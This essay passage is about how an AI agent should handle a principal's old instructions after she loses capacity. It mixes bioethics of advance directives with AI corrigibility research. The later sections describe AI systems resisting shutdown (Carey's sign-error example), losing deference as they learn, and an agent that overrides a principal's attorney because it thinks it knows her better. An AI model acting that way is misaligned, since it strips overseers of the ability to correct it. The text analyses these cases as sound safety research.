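The question's wording probably matters a lot. *Advance care planning standards could be improved by giving patients more flexibility*, a summary from the US health research agency AHRQ, describes a 2005 study of 337 older outpatients and their surrogates. Of the outpatients, 9% thought a surrogate should have no leeway, compared with 39% of the dialysis patients. The outpatients were considering medical decisions in general, whereas the dialysis patients had just made a particular choice and may have felt more attached to it. Among outpatients who wanted a directive, half preferred one containing only general values or goals. The surrogates thought they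 should have less leeway than the patients wanted to give them.

When people write an instruction, it is easy to ask them how much leeway they want to allow. Six of the 15 planning aids in *A review of paper-based advance care planning aids* do this with statements such as "I want my loved ones to do exactly what I've said". An AI agent could ask Ana this for each task, and she might well choose strict obedience for the fees and a lot of leeway for the paper.

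Giving surrogates leeway also lets their own views influence the decision. Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2024) described imaginary hospital patients to a nationally representative US sample and asked respondents what treatment they would recommend. Respondents were more likely to ignore a patient's wish for life-extending treatment if the patient had dementia. Some of the overruled patients would presumably have agreed with the decision, but others would still have wanted the treatment they had asked for.

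### How well relatives predict a choice

A successor who tries to do what Ana would want has to know what that is. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients and their surrogates separately answered questions about hypothetical illnesses. The surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

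A surrogate's confidence is also a poor guide to what the principal wants. Medical Xpress (2018) reported a study in which only 54–59% of surrogates knew what the patient thought of a given state of health, and the extremely confident ones were no more likely to know. If Ana's cousin is sure that Ana would have wanted to break the studio contract, the agent should still ask what Ana said.

The leeway surveys make these numbers a weaker argument against handing decisions to relatives than they first appear. A person who gives her daughter complete leeway may trust her to weigh things up, or want to spare her the burden of carrying out a painful instruction. She isn't asking her daughter to predict what she would choose, so a wrong guess matters less to her than having the right person decide.

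### AI models as predictors

Several groups have tested whether software can predict a patient's choice better than relatives can. Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained one model on demographic facts, one on information likely to be in medical records, and one on richer information about personal preferences. Accuracy reached 70.6%, and all three models predicted participants' choices better than the participants' partners did.

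That comparison is unusually good because the partners were predicting for people in the same sample. Even so, accuracy depends on how divided people are. If 70% of a population wants resuscitation, a program that always answers "yes" is right 70% of the time without using any information about the individual.

Language models can also learn from a person's earlier choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, 28 choices by each of 50 simulated cancer patients. It predicted another 20 with 70.5% accuracy. In a 2026 follow-up, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, it saw up to five choices by each of 605 simulated kidney patients and predicted one more with 80.0% accuracy. The researchers generated these patients from real people's answers, but simulated patients follow a statistical formula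 and have no relatives whose predictions could be compared with the model's. Real people may be harder to predict, though newer models may also be better at it.

A few examples don't always help language models predict a person's decisions. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave models 20 of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a donated kidney, but this produced little or no systematic improvement in their predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network trained on the same 20 examples got 82% right in one version of the test and 76% in another that allowed for indecision, so the examples contained information that the language models failed to use.

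The most ambitious proposal is a "personalised patient preference predictor", a language model trained on one person's own writing and records. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype, but doesn't give the number of participants or compare the prototype with relatives. Ana's agent, with years of her mail, would already have much of the data needed to train such a predictor.

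Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the predictor is unnecessary if a patient's files contain evidence of what she wanted, because people can read that evidence directly, with its context. If the files contain no such evidence, the predictor is unhelpful, because it will produce a plausible answer based on what other people tend to want. The first point is convincing for Ana's March message, which her attorney should simply read. The argument is weaker if the evidence is scattered over thousands of small decisions, none of which is conclusive alone. A model might find a pattern in them that no attorney has time to look for, though it should then show the attorney the letters it relied on.

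Other critics doubt the models' reliability because irrelevant changes in a question's wording can change the answer. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, reply that human judgment has similar faults and that only testing can settle which is worse. They point out that two of the sceptics later developed the Swiss model.

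But however good the software is, nobody can ask an incapacitated patient whether its prediction was right, and a patient who recovers may have changed. Earp and colleagues therefore recommend testing predictors on people who can still answer, including some who are close to losing capacity. These people's answers can change too. Earp and colleagues cite a model that used interviews to predict people's attitudes and values with about 85% accuracy, which was already close to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later.

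Errors may also affect some groups of patients more than others. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that medical records often under-document the preferences of marginalised patients. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have "do not resuscitate" orders, partly because of mistrust and cultural differences. A model can't infer from a missing order which reason applies. Data about the individual patient should help if the records include it.

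### People who want to bind their later selves

Some people want their earlier instructions to override their later wishes. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed a survey of 932 people in the UK with bipolar disorder. Of the respondents, 77% thought it was definitely or probably a good idea for a person's care plan to prevail "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness", 13% were neutral and 10% were against it.

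Gergel and colleagues examined the reasons 565 of them gave. Among the 463 supporters in this group, 89% wrote that their thinking became distorted when they were ill. Of the 65 opponents, about half had practical worries and 40% thought their judgment in a crisis could still be valid. One opponent described a stale grant well: "I may have changed my mind about things and not updated the original plan."

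The 77% is probably too high for people with bipolar disorder as a whole. The question began by saying that "some people think" such a statement is a good idea. The survey went to 20,134 people on a charity's mailing list, and only 5.61%, including carers, completed it. People who care about planning were presumably more likely to answer. An earlier report on the same survey, *Why have I not been told about this?*, found that 88% wanted to plan ahead for losing capacity, but 64% had not done so.

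Still, many of these respondents knew what they were agreeing to. Of those who gave reasons, 62% had been in hospital for their mental health and 34% had experienced compulsory detention. They had been ill and recovered, so they could compare their judgment in the two states. The gambler who locks his savings on Saturday nights may have similar experience, which would make his instruction more credible. Ana had never had a stroke when she wrote her instructions, so she could not know from experience how she would feel after one.

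### From medical choices to an agent's permissions

None of these studies covered how long an AI agent's permission should last, or what the agent should do if its owner died or lost capacity. The interviews about posthumous agents come closer, but they contain only a few anecdotes. Medical surveys are an imperfect substitute, partly because most participants were imagining an illness. Ana had paid her brother's fees every month and knew what they cost her, so her wish to pay them may be more settled than a healthy person's opinion about ventilators. But her paper order could become pointless within a year even if her preferences didn't change.

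The participants are also a narrow group. According to *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, most research on older people's changing preferences has involved white people living at home in North America or Europe. The leeway surveys asked about relatives and doctors, and someone who would let her daughter override an instruction might not let an AI agent do it.

A company that supplies AI agents could measure much of this directly. Every few months, it could show each user in a random sample one of their standing permissions and ask whether they would grant it again, and how much freedom the agent should have if they could no longer answer. The replies would show how often users would not renew a permission for each kind of task, at least among users well enough to reply.

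## Philosophical arguments about earlier and later wishes

Philosophers have argued about which wish should count when someone wants one thing before an illness and another after it. Surveys can show how often people change their minds, but they can't answer this question. Philosophers have mainly discussed cases of dementia, in which a person may have written the earlier wish with great care and later forgotten it.

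### Dworkin's case for the earlier decision

The best-known case concerns Margo, a real Alzheimer's patient. Firlik, a medical student, had expected her life to be bleak but thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo had once signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. Dworkin thought that if she then fell dangerously ill, her doctors should let her die.

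His argument depends on why we respect unwise choices at all. One answer is that people usually know their own interests best. Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, rejects this because we also let people smoke when they agree that smoking is bad for them. He thinks autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own values. From there he argues roughly as follows:

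1. Autonomy protects a person's power to shape her whole life by her own values.
2. The years after she loses that power are still part of her life.
3. Her wishes in those years don't come from that power, so they can't cancel a decision that did.
4. Her last competent decision about those years therefore still governs.

The second premise may seem odd, since Margo no longer cares about what she signed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains that Dworkin answers this by separating two kinds of interest. Experiential interests concern how life feels, such as enjoying music. Critical interests concern whether the things one values actually happen, whether or not one experiences them. For example, a sailor may want someone to look after his wooden boat, and doing so for his sake makes sense even after he dies.

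To support the third premise, Dworkin imagines a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood that is to hold even if he later begs for it. Dworkin thinks doctors should give him the blood if he is competent when he begs, even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow. If an accident has deranged him, they should refuse, because he would be just as appalled when he recovered. Since he would regret the transfusion in both cases, Dworkin concludes that the decision should depend on whether he was competent when he changed his mind. The argument is neat but less persuasive for Margo, because she will never recover and have to live with what the doctors did, as the deranged man would.

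Dworkin accepts that his view has "austere consequences", since it could mean refusing treatment to a patient who pleads to live. He allows that doctors may have good reasons to treat her anyway, but says this would violate her autonomy.

Dworkin's view also requires that the patient actually made a past decision with her present circumstances in mind. He treats a guess about what she would have chosen as only evidence of her best interests. Ana set up her three tasks without a stroke in mind, so even Dworkin wouldn't give her instructions special authority after April. Her critical interests still support paying the care home, because she wanted her brother looked after, and that interest doesn't depend on her being able to check the payments.

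### Replies from the patient's present life

The bioethicist Rebecca Dresser argues that a surrogate must choose for the patient as she is now. A decision can change only the present and future, so Dresser sees no point in serving interests the patient has left behind. Dworkin's sailor example is a good answer to that argument as stated, but looking after the boat takes nothing from the dead sailor, whereas following Margo's directive would end a life she enjoys. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Dresser concludes that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives.

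A second argument is that a directive can rest on a mistaken prediction of what its author's life would be like. Dresser (2018) points out in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* that people often overestimate how much an illness or injury would harm their well-being, and that many patients adapt to lives they once dreaded. This is a serious problem for a healthy person's refusal of treatment, but it hardly affects the care-home payments, because Ana wasn't predicting her own feelings when she arranged them. Dresser would have a stronger objection if the payments left too little money for Ana's own care.

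Agnieszka Jaworska accepts that the earlier self can have authority over the later one but thinks Dworkin gives it that authority too soon. Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines the ability to have values with the ability to act on them in a complicated world. Jaworska's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a patient with moderate Alzheimer's who once prized independence above everything and didn't want to live with the disease. She now cares about her family but is too confused to organise her life around them. Jaworska thinks the patient still has a claim to be heard because she still values something, and that her surrogate's job is to help her act on it. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska therefore disputes Dworkin's claims that such patients can't form critical interests and have lost the capacity for autonomy.

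Seana Shiffrin, another critic of Dworkin, would protect even choices that don't express a value, because she thinks controlling one's own experience matters in itself. *Advance decisions in dementia* similarly argues that patients have some right to autonomy in the present because of the "sense of liberty" it provides.

These differences matter if Ana regains some speech in the autumn and wants the studio to have all her recordings. Jaworska would look for more than an afternoon's enjoyment of an audiobook, which is an experience rather than a value. If Ana played it to every visitor and made clear that she wanted people to hear the books she had published, she would be expressing a value, and her attorney should take it seriously even if she couldn't follow a royalty clause. Dworkin might agree, because he lets mildly impaired people decide for themselves, provided their choices are reasonably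 stable and fit their earlier lives, and a publisher's wish for people to hear her books meets both conditions.

Before the autumn, Ana may have no conflicting wishes. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues that respecting a person's autonomy means honouring only the desires we can attribute to her now. That would undermine Margo's directive, since she has lost the attitudes behind it. But a stroke can take away a person's speech and leave her wishes intact, much as a patient who objects to an operation still objects while asleep. In May, the safest assumption is that Ana still wants her brother cared for and regrets the licence.

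### Whether the earlier person was someone else

A more radical objection is that the patient and the author of the directive may be different people. According to *Descendants and Advance Directives*, Dresser formulated it first. The philosopher Allen Buchanan called it "the slavery argument", and David DeGrazia, another philosopher, called it "the someone-else problem". The argument has three premises:

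1. One person has no right to dictate how others must treat another.
2. A person continues to exist only while enough of her psychology does.
3. Severe dementia can destroy too much of it.

If all three are true, some directives have no more authority over the patient than a stranger's would. Dworkin thinks identity survives even the worst dementia, but admits he would have to give up many of his conclusions if it didn't.

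How much change this would take depends on what links the different periods of a life. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) points to direct psychological links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a character trait. Two periods are more "connected" the more links they share and the stronger those links are. They are "continuous" if a chain of links joins them. A woman may remember nothing of a day 20 years ago, but the chain is unbroken if on each day since she remembered the day before. Parfit compares a person to a nation such as England, whose history we can divide into Anglo-Saxon and medieval periods without expecting an exact boundary.

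An ordinary change of mind breaks very few of these links. When Ana wrote to her friend in March, she still remembered signing the licence, ran the same firm and loved the same brother. Her regret also presupposes that she was the person who signed.

Parfit does describe a case in which a change of ideals might be enough. A young Russian socialist will inherit large estates and wants to give them to the peasants. He signs a document that will transfer the land automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind, and tells her to regard the man who asks as a later self. Years later he has lost his ideals and asks her to consent. She may feel that she owes her promise to the young man she married, and that her middle-aged husband can't release her from it. Parfit claims only that his account of identity makes this view more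 plausible.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, finds the case inconsistent. If the later husband is a different self, the young man was giving away somebody else's inheritance, and on Parfit's view nobody can bind another self by a promise. The wife has probably changed too, so her promise may no longer bind her. Her marriage vows would also have ended with the self she married, which would make her his widow. Beck's simplest objection is the best one. A man who stops being a socialist keeps many of his memories, traits and projects, so he keeps at least some right to release her from her promise.

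At the other extreme, so little of the mind may remain that no second person exists who could be wronged. Buchanan (1988), in *Advance directives and the personal identity problem*, takes this view of patients who are permanently unconscious or whose dementia has destroyed the preconditions for being a person. He and Dan Brock later suggested that the earlier person has something like a property right over what remains, as people have over their own corpses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this controversial when what remains is conscious, and a patient who enjoys music does differ greatly from a corpse.

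The objection therefore works only if brain damage replaces one person with another, which may never happen. A weaker version is easier to accept. Jeff McMahan argues that even within one life, a person should care less about her past or future self as her psychological ties to that self weaken. On this view, if the stroke had badly altered Ana's memory and temperament, her old preferences about her own comfort would count for less.

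### A foreseen weakness or a change of view

Sometimes people want others to ignore their later wishes. The economist Thomas Schelling and the philosopher Jon Elster studied such precommitment, in which someone deliberately limits her future choices. Precommitment is rational if she can judge the matter well now, expects something to impair her judgment later, and expects to return to her present view afterwards. People are often right to expect that their judgment will be impaired. Research reviewed in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) shows that hunger and arousal change how impatient people are and how they judge risks, and that a strong bias towards the present leads people to abandon their own plans.

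Parfit gives the example of a smoker who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs. The friend can refuse him because addiction impairs the smoker's judgment, and extreme pain or temptation might do the same. But if nothing impairs his judgment, most people think he can release the friend from the promise whenever he likes.

When the gambler locks up his savings on Saturday nights, Parfit's view supports keeping them locked. Dworkin's view seems to support unlocking them, because he thinks a competent person who gives in to temptation is still exercising autonomy. However, Dworkin's example is a man who will die without blood, while the gambler only has to wait until Monday. A short delay is consistent with both views, since the gambler gets his money if he still wants it when the temptation has passed.

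A temptation can be hard to tell from a real change of view. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) compares two lifelong atheists who call for a priest on their deathbeds. Bill is terrified of dying and wants comfort. Brenda was moved by Michelangelo's *Pietà* and converted while she still expected to live for many years, but was then fatally injured in a car accident. Pettigrew thinks Bill still has his old values and fear is interfering with his ability to act on them, whereas Brenda's values have changed. Someone who is tempted typically feels pulled in two directions, which need not be true of someone who has changed her mind.

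The cases suggest that an agent could check whether the person predicted this wish and asked others to ignore it, whether the wish has a known temporary cause, such as drink, panic or mania, and whether it remains after that cause has passed. The gambler's Saturday request fails these tests, but the same request on a quiet Tuesday might be a considered change. Ana's regret about the licence also looks considered, because she had never asked anyone to protect her from it, she mentioned it together with a plan to close the firm, and nothing suggests that her judgment was impaired.

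Her delight in the autumn doesn't fit the precommitment argument either. The stroke may have affected her judgment, but she hadn't foreseen it and may never return to her old outlook. Anyone who wants to override her new wish needs a different argument, such as Dworkin's.

### Giving weight to past, present and future values

Pettigrew would weigh the values of a person's earlier and later selves rather than let either self automatically prevail. The theory treats a person as a group of selves with different values, in which the present self makes decisions for all of them, like a company's chief executive. The present self scores each option by multiplying the value each self would place on the result by that self's weight, then adding the products. The weights sum to one.

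In one example, Aneri can become a conservation officer or a police officer. She values the conservation job at 6, now and later. She values police work at 2 now, but would come to value it at 18 if she joined. If her future self gets a share *w* of the total weight, police work scores 2(1 − *w*) + 18*w*. She should join the police only if *w* is greater than ¼, because only then is that score more than 6.

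Pettigrew gives more weight to selves who share more of the present self's memories or values, and to past selves whose sacrifices benefit the present self. In one example, Blandine spent years preparing to be a musician, then suddenly lost interest and won a place to study physics. Her earlier work helped her get the place, so Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give some weight to what she wanted then. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick objected to a related principle, arguing that you can't throw books into people's houses and then demand payment for them. Pettigrew replies that an obligation can be real even if nobody should enforce it. Pettigrew's short statement of the theory, *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), adds that we owe something to future selves because our decisions affect them.

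The theory is less attractive when a decision is irreversible. Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity, though he knows that when he retires he will want his children to have the money. Pettigrew thinks he should sign, partly because his values will be so different by then. But this reasoning gives the least weight to the future selves who would object most, so it could justify almost any irrevocable grant, including the licence Ana signed.

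The result is also more sensitive to the weights than anyone could justify. Suppose Ana's attorney tries to score the option of sending the studio everything in the autumn. The Ana who signed the licence would value it at 4, the Ana who wrote in March at −6 and the Ana who loves her audiobook at 8. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the total is 0.2, slightly in favour. Moving 0.1 of the weight from the Ana who loves her audiobook to the Ana who wrote in March changes the total to −1.2. The attorney would also have to decide which Ana counts as the "present self" that sets the weights, since Ana can no longer do the calculation herself.

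*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), which discusses how AI systems should plan for people whose preferences change, raises another problem. A person's current values may already include how much she wants her future self's wishes to count, so it is unclear how to separate the weights from the values. The gambler, for example, wants his savings to be safe and wants his Saturday self to have no say. Even so, the theory is useful because an attorney who applies it must state which of Ana's wishes to discount and why.

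### Promises and instructions

So far the conflict has been between one person's earlier and later wishes, but a promise gives someone else a claim, and only that person can release the one who made it. Ana made a promise to the studio in the licence, so her regret doesn't cancel it, just as a borrower's regret doesn't cancel a debt.

Her instruction to buy paper gave nobody a claim against her. She gave it for her own firm's sake, and if she had cancelled it in February, she would have wronged neither the agent nor the merchant. Once the purpose has gone, she owes the order to no one. The gambler's arrangement is similar. Even if his agent has promised him to keep the savings locked, he received the promise, so he can waive it when his judgment is clear.

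The care-home payments are less clear because they benefit her brother. Receiving a benefit doesn't by itself create a claim, since someone who buys a friend lunch every Friday is free to stop. But if Ana told her brother he could count on the money, and he gave up his flat because of it, she has an obligation to him. The agent may find such a promise in her mail. Her silence wouldn't end that promise, though her brother could release her from it.

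Parfit's view of identity is a problem for this account, because it makes it more plausible that someone who has changed greatly starts with "a clean slate". A promise can cover all the later selves of the person who receives it, but it is harder to see how it could bind the later selves of the person who makes it. Beck thinks that nobody who accepted this could sincerely make a long-term promise. But Parfit himself mentions that later selves might inherit commitments, as children perhaps inherit their parents'. This seems fair in Ana's case, because if she still has the money the studio paid her, she can hardly keep it while disowning what she promised in return.

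### Where the positions agree about Ana

In May, nearly all these arguments support paying the care home. Ana valued her brother's care for its own sake, probably still does, and may have promised it. Only the identity objection could imply that the instruction is no longer hers, and it requires a far greater change than losing her speech. Dresser's concern for her present welfare would justify stopping the payments if she needed the money herself.

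Ana's past and March selves agree even more easily about the paper. Her past self wanted to publish books and her March self wanted to close the firm, but neither wanted £20,000 of paper for a business that no longer prints anything.

The studio has a claim only to the recordings Ana promised. Everyone has reason not to send the rest while her last known attitude is regret. They could disagree in the autumn if she is delighted and wants to send everything. Jaworska would ask whether she now values having people hear her, Dworkin whether she is still in charge of her life, and Pettigrew how closely her new values are connected to her old ones. Those questions take time to answer, and her attorney can always send the recordings later.

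## Formal models of acting on an old instruction

Waiting for Ana's attorney is useful because the attorney may choose better than the agent would. Game theory can quantify that benefit and how much an agent loses when its principal can no longer answer.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but isn't sure how good its plan would be for her. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for her to either switch it off or let it go ahead.

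Call the plan's value to her U, and suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The robot's options are then worth:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to a human who knows U and chooses rationally: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring is best because the human lets the good plan through and stops the bad one. Acting is worth E[U], the plan's average value, and deferring to a rational human is worth E[max(U, 0)], the average after replacing every negative value with zero. Deferring is never worse than acting or stopping, and it is better than both whenever the plan could turn out either good or bad, so even a robot that is 99% sure of its plan has some reason not to disable its off switch.

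Without the human, acting is worth −2 and stopping is worth 0, so the robot should stop. It loses 6 points of value, all of which came from her knowledge.

But an agent might not notice that Ana can no longer respond. In the game, the plan goes ahead unless the human presses the switch. If Ana's agent announced the January paper order and waited for an objection, none would come, so it would always buy the paper. Waiting would then be worth −2, the same as acting. An agent that needed a "yes" would always stop, which is better with these numbers. But if the chance of a good plan were 0.8, acting would be worth 4, and an agent that needed a "yes" would miss that gain.

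A successor with imperfect judgment can still restore some of the lost value. Relatives in the medical studies predicted a patient's choice correctly 68% of the time. If Ana's attorney were right that often about both good and bad plans, deferring to the attorney would be worth 0.6 × 0.68 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.32 × 20, or about 1.5. Deferring would be better than stopping if the attorney's accuracy were above 57%.

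Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also worked out when a human's mistakes make deferring a bad idea. Suppose the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and let π(U) be the chance that the human allows a plan of value U. Compared with the robot's better alternative, deferring gains

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C),

where π′(U) is how quickly that chance rises as the plan improves, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. So deferring is worth more when the robot is uncertain and the human's choices depend closely on how good the plan is. Their example of the opposite case is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler might press a big red button for any reason. After Ana's stroke, her response no longer depends on the plan at all, so the first term is zero and deferring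 to her gains nothing.

The agent may also know things that the human doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a human wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system her computer has, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code works on. Always waiting for the human's decision isn't the best policy, even though she is rational and both want the same result, because she doesn't know whether the code will work on her computer. Ana's attorney, who hasn't read her mail, would have a similar problem. The agent should show the attorney the relevant letters rather than treat its extra knowledge as a reason to decide alone.

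### When the agent is confident and wrong

An agent that is wrong about what its principal values can refuse to defer even when it would gain from deferring. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes an AI that chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the human and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the AI values the −50 result at +54. This AI prefers the risky action whichever result it expects, so nothing the human tells it, including an order to shut down, changes what it does. The disaster happens in 5% of cases and lowers the human's expected payoff by 2.5, which is more than the human could gain from the game.

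Hard-coding the AI to obey a shutdown order helps, because the human can then ask for the safe action and shut down any AI that starts on the risky one, for an average gain of 0.9. But the problem returns if the AI can avoid situations in which it would receive the order. Another possible fix is to give the AI, when it shuts down, as much reward as it expected from continuing, so that it has no reason to resist. In one of Carey's examples, a trivial reward for going around the button was enough to make this fix fail. Carey concludes that an AI needs a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system has serious errors.

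Ana's agent could make this kind of mistake if it treated her March message as proof that she liked working with the studio. It might then dismiss her attorney's order to stop as a misunderstanding. A separate module that halted deliveries on the attorney's order would still protect her, provided it recognised the attorney.

### How long an instruction stays reliable

The off-switch game has a single moment of decision, so it doesn't account for Ana's instructions getting older every month. A simple model can add time, but only as an illustration with example numbers. Nobody has measured the real numbers for AI agents, and the medical surveys of changing preferences can't supply them because they covered different choices.

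If a principal's wishes about a task change at a constant monthly rate L, the chance that an authorization still reflects them after t months is exp(−Lt). If L is 0.05, the chance is 95% after a month and 55% after a year.

Let acting bring a benefit b if the grant still reflects her wishes and do harm c if it doesn't, and let doing nothing be worth zero. Acting is worth b × exp(−Lt) − c × (1 − exp(−Lt)), which is positive until

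t = (1/L) × ln((b + c)/c).

With L = 0.05, an agent should rely on a permission for 13.9 months if the harm equals the benefit, but for only 2.1 months if the harm is nine times as large. A single time limit for all permissions would therefore be wrong for most of them, even if the wishes behind them changed at the same rate.

### What silence adds

This calculation ignores everything that happens after the grant, including the principal's failure to cancel it. Suppose a principal who had changed her mind would have revoked the grant with probability q, and one who hadn't would have left it alone. By Bayes' rule, her silence raises the agent's confidence from p to

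p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

Here p is the agent's initial confidence that its principal approves of an action, and q is the probability that she would object if she disapproved. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.9, her silence raises the agent's confidence to 0.94. If q is 0, its confidence stays at 0.6. The rational human in the off-switch game always objects when she disapproves, so q is 1 and her silence proves that she approves. Ana's stroke reduces q to 0 because she can no longer object.

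Ana's case uses both calculations. Suppose she set up her brother's payments three years before the stroke. With L at 0.05, the grant's age alone would imply only a 17% chance that she still wanted them. But she saw the money leave her account every month. If each month she had a 50% chance of cancelling a payment she no longer wanted, confidence that she still wanted the payments would have settled at about 95%. From April there is no new evidence to renew that confidence, so it falls to about 90% in May and 60% by the following January.

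The agent should therefore base its confidence on how long ago Ana could last have objected, not on how long ago she gave the instruction. It also shouldn't count payments made after April as further approval. A list of current permissions won't show when she could last have objected, much as such lists lacked the history that agents needed in the ResidualAuth experiments.

Ana's ability to object isn't quite enough, because something also has to bring the matter to her attention. She could have cancelled the paper order until April, but she probably last thought about it in January, when the firm bought paper, so the clock for that order should start closer to January than to April.

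Her silence about the recordings is weak evidence for another reason. The March message shows that she could regret a licence for weeks without changing the agent's instructions, so q was lower than the agent might have assumed. If the message reduces the agent's confidence to 40%, and the harm from an unwanted delivery equals the benefit from a wanted one, the agent shouldn't deliver even on the first day after the stroke.

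### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out at least three things that matter for Ana:

- Harm from stopping. The model treats doing nothing as harmless, but Ana's brother could lose his place. Suppose an unwanted payment costs as much as a wanted one gains, and wrongly stopping costs ten times that. The agent then needs only 8% confidence to keep paying, which it would have for about four years after April.
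- Partial reversibility. An agent can act on less confidence when it could later undo most of the damage, for example by reselling unwanted paper.
- Promises. A promise to her brother or the studio could be a reason to carry out an old instruction that Ana no longer likes.

The constant rate is also unrealistic. Ana's love for her brother probably doesn't fade by 5% a month, and her paper order could become pointless in a day if her firm closed. The agent should check whether the firm is still open before it calculates anything.

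*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proposes a standard that needs no such rates. An agent may act only if it deals with every assumption behind the action before the user loses the chance to object. It can do this by observing that the assumption holds, getting the user's decision, or telling the user about it while there is still time to undo the action. In the last case, the agent might cancel a flight booking and then mention that a second booking also matched the request.

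One assumption behind the paper order is that the firm still prints books. From April the agent can't ask Ana whether it does, and telling her would achieve nothing, so it has to find out for itself or tell someone who can object on her behalf. The standard works less well for her feelings about the studio, which the agent can't observe.

### Corrigibility and fully updated deference

Corrigibility became a technical term in 2015, when Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong set out conditions for an AI that people could correct. In Carey's summary, such an AI should shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, have no incentive to prevent this or to press the button itself, and create other agents only if those agents also obey. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the 2015 conditions also included a tendency to repair broken safety measures.

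Soares and colleagues looked for a way to make an AI indifferent to its own shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes stable indifference as an unsolved design problem. The off-switch game offers another approach, in which an uncertain AI accepts correction because it can learn from it.

However, that reason weakens as the AI learns. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call this the problem of fully updated deference, and they raised it as an objection to the uncertainty approach favoured by Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that plans to cover the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but isn't certain which colour that is. At first it has a reason to listen to people, but it could study them until it knew the colour, and after that it would learn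 nothing from an order to stop.

One reply is that an AI that had really learned what people want would do no harm by ignoring them. This is true but not very reassuring, because an AI with Carey's sign error would also believe it had finished learning, and people would need the switch most in that case.

An agent that had read all of Ana's mail could have the same problem on a small scale. It might conclude that it knew her better than her attorney did and treat the attorney's instructions as errors. It could even overrule Ana herself in the autumn because her new wishes didn't fit the pattern in her letters.

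### Making corrigibility the only goal

In *0. CAST* (short for "corrigibility as singular target"), Max Harms, who works at MIRI, instead proposes that developers train an AI to have corrigibility as its only goal, because any other goal could give it a reason to resist correction. Such an agent would try to keep its principal able to fix its mistakes, rather than try to work out what the principal truly wants and provide it. It would obey commands because they are one way of fixing those mistakes.

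A purely obedient agent is only as good as whoever commands it. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025), a later paper on the proposal, accepts that such an agent would need careful governance to prevent misuse. If a thief persuaded Ana's agent that he was her attorney, it would obey him just as fully.

The theory is also unfinished. Harms proposed that the agent maximise a mathematical measure of its principal's power, but a later note in *0. CAST* reports that this measure "failed catastrophically". An agent could have scored well on it by ruining the world. As of October 2025, essentially nobody had tested the proposal in practice, according to the notes to Robert Wiblin's interview with Harms.

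In one of the proposal's short stories about an imaginary corrigible agent, the principal dies. The agent leaves a note explaining that it no longer has a principal, finishes the order it was carrying out and goes dormant. If the principal had appointed a successor, the agent would obey the successor instead. It would react the same way if the principal had been missing for a long time without explanation.

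That is sensible for a job with an end, such as painting a car, but a monthly payment has no such end. Ana's agent might pay the care home in May, treat the order as complete and leave her brother without money in June.

### Past commands and present corrections

A corrigible agent must obey old commands but also accept new ones that contradict them. Harms (2024), in *5. Open Corrigibility Questions*, asks what gives the newer command priority. The essay *why should corrigible agents favor the present* explores this question through the example of a principal who on Monday orders apples every week and on Tuesday switches to oranges.

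The agent can't obey only the principal's present commands, because every command is in the past by the time the agent carries it out. It also can't give all commands equal weight, because then a single instruction to buy oranges would change nothing after 364 daily instructions to buy apples. The essay concludes that a corrigible agent can respect old commands, and can even be slow to respond to new ones, as long as the principal can still correct it.

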